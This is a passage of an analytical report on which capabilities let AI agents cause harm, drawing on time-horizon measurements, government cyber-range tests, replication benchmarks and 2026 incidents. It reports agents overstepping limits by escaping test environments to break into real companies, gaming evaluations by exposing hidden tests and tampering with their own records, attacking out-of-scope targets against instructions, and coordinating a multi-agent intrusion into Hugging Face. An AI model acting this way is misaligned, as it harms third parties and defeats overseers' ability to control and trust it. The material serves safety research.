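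These results suggest that a model can fail at a long task without failing to reason. In one well-known experiment, models solved short puzzles but failed on longer versions. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before failing, so they could probably work out what to do.

Adding numbers is much simpler than breaking into a network, which offers many possible actions and more than one good plan. The researchers also counted a task as failed after any mistake, so the experiment didn't account for repairs. It shows that execution can fail by itself, but not how often execution is the limiting capability in real work.

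### Half-lives and the puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

For more realistic tasks, the usual measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent may take much less time than the expert, or more.

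Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a task would take a human, much as radioactive atoms decay. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task and a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

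This is the formula *pⁿ* with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's figures, which are taken from Ord for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025), for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
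| Constant failure rate (prediction) | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The prediction is fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but wrong by a factor of more than three for Claude Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon grew almost fivefold between these two models, while the 80% horizon didn't double.

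There are two main explanations. Agents might become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, perhaps because getting started is the hardest part. Or some tasks might be much harder for an agent than others that take a person equally long.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord adopted the first explanation and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with an extra number, *k*, to METR's data. A *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower *k* means a falling one. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, whose success declines more slowly on very long tasks. But a *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, which is still higher than the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord wrote that this puzzled him and that the data for any single model are noisy.

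*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot establish whether an agent becomes more or less reliable during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, with a half-life of ten hours on the 70% of tasks that are easy and 20 minutes on the 30% that are hard. The agent fails nearly all of the hard tasks that take a few hours but completes most of the easy ones of that length. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 hours 51 minutes and its 80% horizon is 26 minutes. These are almost exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, even though this agent's reliability never changes during a task.

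Running each task several times can show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed twice in a row on 25% of them. In the invented example, it succeeds twice on 36%, because it tends to succeed both times on the easy tasks.

When Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs, there was no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes. But the same pattern could appear if tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. In the newer data, the pattern disappears when Zhao separates tasks with measured human times from tasks with estimated ones. The tests also rely on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, such as that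 difficulty varies in the same way among short tasks as among long ones.

Differences between tasks are therefore the more likely explanation for the gap, so an agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes may still be reliable on some much longer harmful tasks. In the invented example, the agent succeeds on 87% of the easier two-hour tasks. If a harmful task is one of those, the 80% horizon makes the agent seem less dangerous than it is.

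### How long are the horizons now?

In May 2026, METR's tracker estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are provisional because they come from a second-hand account of the update.

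Comparisons over time also need some care. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January using a new set of tasks, and the estimates changed somewhat, though most stayed within the earlier margins of error.

Cheating can change the measurements more. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often models cheat.

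Cheating makes the horizon uncertain, but it also supports the argument from planning, because the model found a forbidden way to reach an ordinary goal. Finding and exploiting the flaw took skill, so anyone estimating how much harm an agent could do shouldn't simply discard those runs as failures.

The biggest limitation is the tasks. They mostly involve software, a computer can score them, and no other agents or people interfere. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that agents still struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to look for information. The study also had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%.

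Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the measure therefore greatly overestimates what agents can do in real research. OpenAI's figures partly support him. According to the press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A 50% horizon based on these tasks would be roughly three hours, far short of a working week.

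The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, which is further evidence that difficulty depends on much more than length. The difference between the two groups of tasks is also evidence of this. If the longer tasks take twice as long and agents fail at a constant rate over time, a 46% success rate should fall to 21% (0.46 squared), not 35%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved, so the rise since March isn't a clean measure of progress.

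Nobody has measured a time horizon for harmful action specifically. It might be shorter than METR's figures, because victims can fight back and the work can require strategic judgment, where METR finds agents much weaker. For some attacks it might be longer, because the agent gets the kind of clear feedback that helps it most, such as whether a login worked. Multi-step hacking tests give more direct evidence than METR's figures do.

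METR's figures show a very large improvement in sustained execution, and better error repair seems to be an important cause. Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4, which often repeated an action that had already failed.

### Do language models really plan?

The argument that planning enables harmful action would be much weaker if language models only imitated plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that this is the case. They accept that models are good at suggesting plausible plans, but argue that a separate program has to check each one and send it back if it doesn't work.

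Some of the evidence comes from PlanBench, a set of planning problems from the same research group. Many of its problems involve stacking blocks into a given arrangement by moving one block at a time. In a disguised version, the moves have unrelated names but the rules stay the same. The new names wouldn't affect a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on remembered examples should do worse. Early GPT models failed most of the ordinary problems and nearly all the disguised ones. In 2024 the group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length. It solved nearly all the ordinary problems, though it did much worse on the disguised ones.

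Language models can now plan to some extent, though they seem to plan better in familiar settings. This limitation offers little protection against harmful action. Computer networks, cloud services and code-sharing sites are among the most familiar settings for a model because so much of its training text describes them.

A model's need for an outside checker is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because an agent with tools already has one. It tries a command, reads the error message and revises its plan. Through this trial and error, it can break into a server even if the model could never have written a correct plan in advance. The method works badly only where a wrong guess does irreversible damage or exposes the agent.

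For Carlsmith's argument, a system plans if it behaves enough like a planner for people to predict its actions on that basis, whatever "really" happens inside it. The agent that attacked myNetwork meets this standard, at least in how it timed its fake review.

Where models do their planning matters more in practice than whether "planning" is the right word for it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year. The tests used questions rather than tasks with tools, so the result isn't directly comparable with METR's. But it suggests that models still have to write down most of any long plan, which a monitor can then read, even if models sometimes leave out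 what determined a decision.

### Do long runs fail in pursuit of a goal?

Another objection is that models can plan but may not stick to a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that make no sense.

They use a standard way of dividing up errors. *Bias* is the part of the error that stays the same when a model repeats a task, and *variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

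incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

An agent that should pay a £100 invoice but always pays £150 has an incoherence of 0, because it makes the same mistake every time. If its payments instead range from £50 to £150 and average £100, its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones in some experiments and less coherent in others. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

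Agents doing long scientific tasks show similar lapses. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports that agents sometimes stopped a long training process on weak or invented evidence, and sometimes submitted a worse solution than one they had already found. In five of 42 runs with one type of scaffold, the command line temporarily stopped responding and the agent kept repeating that it was stuck. A model with these lapses would probably struggle to sustain a long, secret campaign.

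But an agent can pursue a goal within each run even when its behavior varies between runs. Suppose ten copies of an agent can't get some data they need. Three look for a weakness in the server, three try passwords they have found, two write to an employee under a false name and two give up. The outcomes vary a lot, so the measured incoherence could be high, yet eight of the ten are pursuing the same goal by forbidden means. To find out whether an agent is pursuing a goal, researchers have to look at how its actions fit together within a run.

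Some harms also require coherence. A random mistake can delete a database, but breaking into a company takes a long series of actions that fit together, which random mistakes would almost never produce. A model can also be confused and persistent in the same run, as in the attack on myNetwork.

The incoherence study gives good reason to expect many accidents from long runs, and accidents may well outnumber deliberate break-ins. It is much weaker evidence that break-ins won't happen, because even if only a small share of failures are coherent, they could matter when companies run agents millions of times.

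### Could AI keep understanding and drop agency?

If planning and execution are what make a capable system dangerous, developers could try to build systems that understand the world without acting in it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

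The proposal targets steps 1 and 2 of the argument from planning. A system that has no objective and doesn't select actions has no use for money or computing power, however well it understands what they could do. Some valuable work may not need agency, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, which Carlsmith mentions.

The simple loop that turns a language model into an agent would do the same for any predictor. The program as a whole would have a goal even though the predictor has none. Suppose the program repeatedly queries the predictor for the command most likely to get a certain file, then runs it. If that command exploits a weakness in somebody else's server, an accurate predictor will output it. The loop could therefore produce the same kind of harm as today's agents, even though nobody asked for a break-in.

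This shows that a non-agentic model isn't safe in every use, but the proposal is still useful. The system becomes an agent only if somebody decides to build the loop, and people can inspect, limit or prohibit that decision. The same predictor could also estimate whether the server's owner would allow the command, and the program could refuse to run it if the owner probably wouldn't. A model with goals of its own might give a misleading answer. The guardrail depends on how accurate those estimates are. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models, so we don't know whether a system could be that capable without acquiring goals in training.

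Carlsmith describes a less drastic option of giving systems only short-term objectives. An agent whose objectives extend only an hour ahead has less time to benefit from gaining power, so it has a reason to seek power in fewer situations. Limiting how long agents run would similarly restrict what they can carry out. But many harmful actions take less than an hour, and short objectives would also rule out much of the work that companies want agents to do.

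That demand is the main practical obstacle to dropping agency. According to the press report on OpenAI's figures, the company's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher every day, up from 0.5. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September.

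## How much depends on access and technical skill?

A company that uses agents doesn't have to give them unrestricted access to its systems. This suggests a rival view of what most enables harmful action, that a model's access matters more than its reasoning ability. Willison, a software developer, interpreted the attack on myNetwork this way. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given their open internet access and disabled filters.

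### Setting capabilities aside

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) bases its approach to preventing loss of control on access. It leaves out capabilities and propensities and focuses on three factors outside the model.

- *Deployment context* is what the agent is for and where it works. Ordering medicines for a hospital is riskier than ordering novels for a bookshop.
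- *Affordances* are the things around the agent that it could use to affect the world, such as an email account or a link to a supplier.
- *Permissions* are what the agent may do with its affordances. The hospital might let it draft orders but not send them.

Stix and colleagues advise the hospital to remove any affordance the task doesn't need, keep permissions to the minimum, and check which other systems would fail if the agent failed.

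They argue on practical grounds that researchers know too little about which capabilities lead to loss of control to base rules on them yet, whereas a hospital can list an agent's permissions now. They don't claim to have shown that capabilities matter less.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They argue that people can keep a very capable system from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe, much as they control other dangerous technologies. They are less hopeful about giving a system great power and relying on its good values. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. The two papers disagree largely about whether limits set by people will hold as models become more skilled at getting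 around them.

### Degrees of loss of control

Access also affects how bad an incident can become. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by *severity*, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and *persistence*, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They arrive at three degrees:

- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
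- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

To place the boundaries, they searched 130 works for scenarios and found 40 about loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to cost. They put each cost on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

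A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about seven points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues based the dollar figure on a US government threshold for counting a cyberattack as a national event, adjusted for inflation.

The categories are useful, but the graph behind them is weaker than it looks. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the two always rise and fall together on the graph, though in reality they can differ. If an agent published one patient's medical records, for example, the harm would be small in scale but nearly impossible to stop once other people had copied them. The 12 scenarios also cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, so none of them is a deviation.

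Judging by the losses reported so far, the incidents of 2026 are all deviations. Whether they count as loss of control depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues discuss an earlier case in which a coding agent wiped a live database after people had told it to change nothing. The case fits the definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It doesn't fit the 2025 definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

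### An accidental experiment

In 2026, several developers discovered that agents in hacking tests could reach the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used the same testing partner, Irregular, whose test environments were connected to the internet by mistake.

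According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access but didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude had broken into three real organisations across six of them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later because its AI-assisted search had missed it. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes Google's three cases.

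| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | It recognised that the system was real but didn't stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | It decided that it was still in a simulation |
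| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Google Gemini | Broke into three companies | It stopped each time, according to Google |

Meta has disclosed less. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Meta said its model did not escape a secure environment or carry out an advanced attack.

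Access clearly mattered in the cases where agents reached real companies through an open connection. If the environments had been sealed, the same agents on the same tasks would have had to break out first. The attacks took little skill. Anthropic describes the techniques in its first three incidents as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Gemini got into two companies with login details that someone had left publicly accessible. Many older models could probably have done the same.

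But access doesn't explain how the runs ended. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model both inferred that they had reached real systems, but only the research model stopped, which looks like a difference in propensity. Mythos 5 failed partly because of poor situational awareness. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because its computer gave the year as 2026. A model that understood its situation better might have done less harm.

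Anthropic and Google both play down the role of propensity. Anthropic considers its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the prompts had misled the models. Google says its cases weren't misalignment, because Gemini stopped. False prompts are a good excuse only for an agent that never suspects they are false, and Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, a conclusion that favoured finishing the task. According to ITPro, Anthropic later wrote that the behaviour was more severe than any it had previously reported and included "biased reasoning".

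These cases make a flawed experiment because the models faced different tasks and targets. The published cases also include only those in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often an agent leaves an accidental connection unused. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better but says it would need more tests to be confident.

In the July runs, by comparison, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. The task prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and put several systems out of bounds, but OpenAI notes that it didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took all the unsanctioned actions, while the other five models had the same connection and took none in 44 runs. So access alone was not enough, though the runs can't show whether those five models lacked the skill or the inclination.

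### How skilled are the models?

AISI measures technical skill with cyber ranges. The best known is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a less reliable source, gives a later figure of 6 in 10 for Mythos.

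AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has strong defences, unlike The Last Ones, which is a small network with weak ones. Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately add a way in. AISI told the agents only that they had to gain administrator control of the range's research systems.

| Model | Range | Result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | First model to finish; later reported at 6 of 10 | April to May 2026 |
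| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | Spring 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Reported December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | Reported December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Reported December 2026 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Nine months earlier, no model had finished even the weakly defended range.

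Zero Energy lacked several protections that real companies have, including a security team watching the network. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises British organisations on security, warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

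Access affected even this result. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as admitting that a set-up error let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than AISI had intended. The simulation therefore shows what a skilled agent can do from a foothold inside a network, but provides much less evidence about whether it could have gained that foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

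### Is technical skill a separate ability?

Technical skill could be a separate ability, or it could be knowledge, reasoning, planning and sustained execution applied to computers. AISI's description of the Zero Energy runs supports the second view. The agents formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and repaired their own tools. They also needed to know a lot about operating systems and cryptography, but apart from the subject matter, none of this is specific to hacking.

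Tests of single skills point the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Sol was already strong at the first two, yet it never completed Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every uninterrupted run. Small differences on single steps compound over a whole attack. An agent with an 85% chance of success at each step would complete 20 independent steps in only 4% of attempts. The two tests used different tasks, so this is at most a partial explanation, but it is consistent with the newer model being better mainly at combining skills.

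Results on The Last Ones, a 32-step range, provide some evidence for the same distinction. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level single tasks (71.4% to 68.6%), but it finished the range less often, according to the reported figures. Each model made ten attempts at the range, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

General ability is a weaker explanation for the scores on avoiding detection. They hardly changed between the two models, although better general reasoning or planning should have raised them. Hiding from a defender may require modelling what the defender notices, and training may offer little practice at that. Skill is therefore also uneven within a field, which evaluators would miss if they looked only at a model's general scores.

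It seems most sensible for evaluators to measure technical skill separately without counting it as a sixth basic ability. OpenAI measures it separately in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the highest cyber level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level.

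### When skill meets willingness

A skilled model might stay within its instructions. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would, using a simulation where the model could attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

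Completing an attack requires both deciding to attack and having the skill to succeed, so the rise from 6.3% of runs for Sol to 29.2% for Astra could come from either. Suppose, hypothetically, that both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. Sol would then have succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, and the whole difference would be due to skill. But AISI also found that Astra was more likely to carry out unsanctioned activities in general, such as creating fake identities, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

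AISI counted how often models cheated in ordinary hacking tests, for example by taking prohibited shortcuts. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The two models with the best scores on expert tasks, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, cheated less than GPT-5.4, which had a much lower score. The rate of cheating therefore doesn't seem to rise with skill, at least among these five, but the damage that rule-breaking can do does. GPT-5.5 and Sol cheated at almost the same rate, but only Sol completed a supply-chain attack in the simulation.

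Unlike the older models, GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the question. Clearer instructions helped, but even after AISI specified that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

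OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be right, because a model can break fewer rules across a wide range of situations and still do worse in one that offers a tempting and difficult route to its goal. The simulation is also limited because Astra may have noticed that it was in one and behaved differently.

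### Could a model copy itself?

Self-replication would weaken limits on access more than any other harm, because a model running on computers it has obtained for itself no longer depends on the permissions its developer set.

RepliBench, a set of tests AISI published in spring 2025, divides replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of a secured system, getting the copy running on new computers, and keeping it running there. The researchers tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, scored above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted. The researchers concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat.

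The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. An agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time. This is the right measure if failed attempts have no consequences, but it poorly predicts whether an agent could complete every stage in a row while somebody was trying to stop it.

In the tests, the models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights when security was simple. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that kept running reliably, tasks that depend on access and sustained execution.

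Mythos 5's attempt to publish its package is one example of a later model facing a real identity check. The model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number and failed several times to get money for one, but eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. Opening an email account is much easier than paying for a data centre's worth of computers, but Mythos 5 showed the persistence that RepliBench found lacking in 2025.

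In its first three incidents, Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out or deliberately trying to escape. By December 2025, AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI has since observed deception of real people, but that is a different ability from replication.

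To copy itself, an agent would also usually have to break into the developer's servers, because it runs on an ordinary computer and exchanges text with a model on those servers. Models with public weights lack this protection, since anybody can download them. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Whoever runs an open-weight model also decides what it may access, which makes permissions much harder to enforce.

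### Can a skilled agent widen its own access?

The case for putting access first is strongest if systems have only the access people give them. Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes two ways to reach a point where a single malfunction could cause a catastrophe. People may connect capable systems to more and more important things, or a system may exploit weaknesses to extend its own access beyond what anyone intended.

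Agents have already gained access they were not given, on a small scale. At the start of a test run, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, which left the task impossible. It tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then left the test environment, found a password for an outside machine, used it to become an administrator, and collected more passwords and changed settings to get further in.

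That run needed a weakness that somebody had left behind. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. This difference matters for the access-first view because a careful administrator can find and close an open connection, but can't close a flaw that only the agent has discovered. On Zero Energy, the Astra models started with no logins and gained control of the research systems.

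Limiting access can still prevent much of the harm that agents now cause. A sealed connection would have kept Opus 4.7 away from a real company's data, and a token with narrower permissions would have protected the PocketOS database. Access limits are also easier to change than a model's reasoning or values. But a more skilled model may get around limits that stop a weaker one. Anthropic now argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in, even when everything inside them is fictional.

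## Which capabilities did the incidents of 2026 draw on?

The best-documented case of agents widening their own access is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on it and let three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

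The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

### The attack day by day

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on Sol.

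There had been warnings. OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May, when an agent that lacked a file left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" on Artifactory, the server from which agents installed software packages. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of that server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

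| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task opens the main message board |
| 9 July | A second agent takes over its research and assigns work to others |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents read files on a Hugging Face server in the early morning and run their own commands there by about 16:00 |
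| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers, but many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices agents breaking into its own systems and connects them to the attack |

Nobody knows why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. The researchers suspect that some outside process ended their runs.

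### Noticing the other agents

In an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym tasks, the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag, which the test's designers hadn't intended. Agents given these tasks searched Artifactory for another way to pass and saw traces of other agents' downloads. To use the traces, an agent had to infer that others were working in parallel, that some might have the same problem, and that they would look in the same place. These inferences require situational awareness and some theory of mind.

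The collective attack would not have happened if no agent had been able to make that inference. Some agents might still have trespassed, because in May one had already used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token to search for a file. But no single agent's insight was essential, since another group had started a board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that opened the main board didn't know about the earlier one.

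The agents may also have been repeating something they had learned. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board, so the model could have picked up the habit of looking for one.

### Writing to one another

The agents needed only basic writing ability. They wrote most messages as folder names, in capitals and underscores. The first message on the main board ended "SEEK_IDEA" and gave so little context that a person would struggle to follow it. Other agents understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The agents also exchanged about 6,000 files, many containing code, which could be more useful than any description.

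Persuasion mattered in one part of the project, where agents recruited others to run experiments on how the test worked. These experiments would probably make the agents that ran them fail their own tasks. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save "hundreds". Agents joined the attack itself readily, with little persuasion.

Persuading people played almost no part, unlike in the attack on myNetwork. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

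### Working out how the test was scored

Within hours of opening the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct answer to any task. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they didn't submit these answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have submitted its flag and received a perfect score.

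This mistake was hard to correct because an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't tell the others whether it passed. The agents therefore looked for information about the scorer, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find it. The same mistake led some of them to tamper with the records of their own work.

Wijk and colleagues had Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers didn't check the classifications in detail, and the two motives are difficult to separate.

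Retrieval and reasoning therefore contributed to the attack, but so did the agents' misunderstanding of the scoring. The agents were good enough to solve most of the problem, and if they had also understood the scoring, they could have cheated without touching Hugging Face. Agents too weak to work out the flags would have had more reason to steal answers, though they would also have been worse at breaking in.

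### Dividing the work

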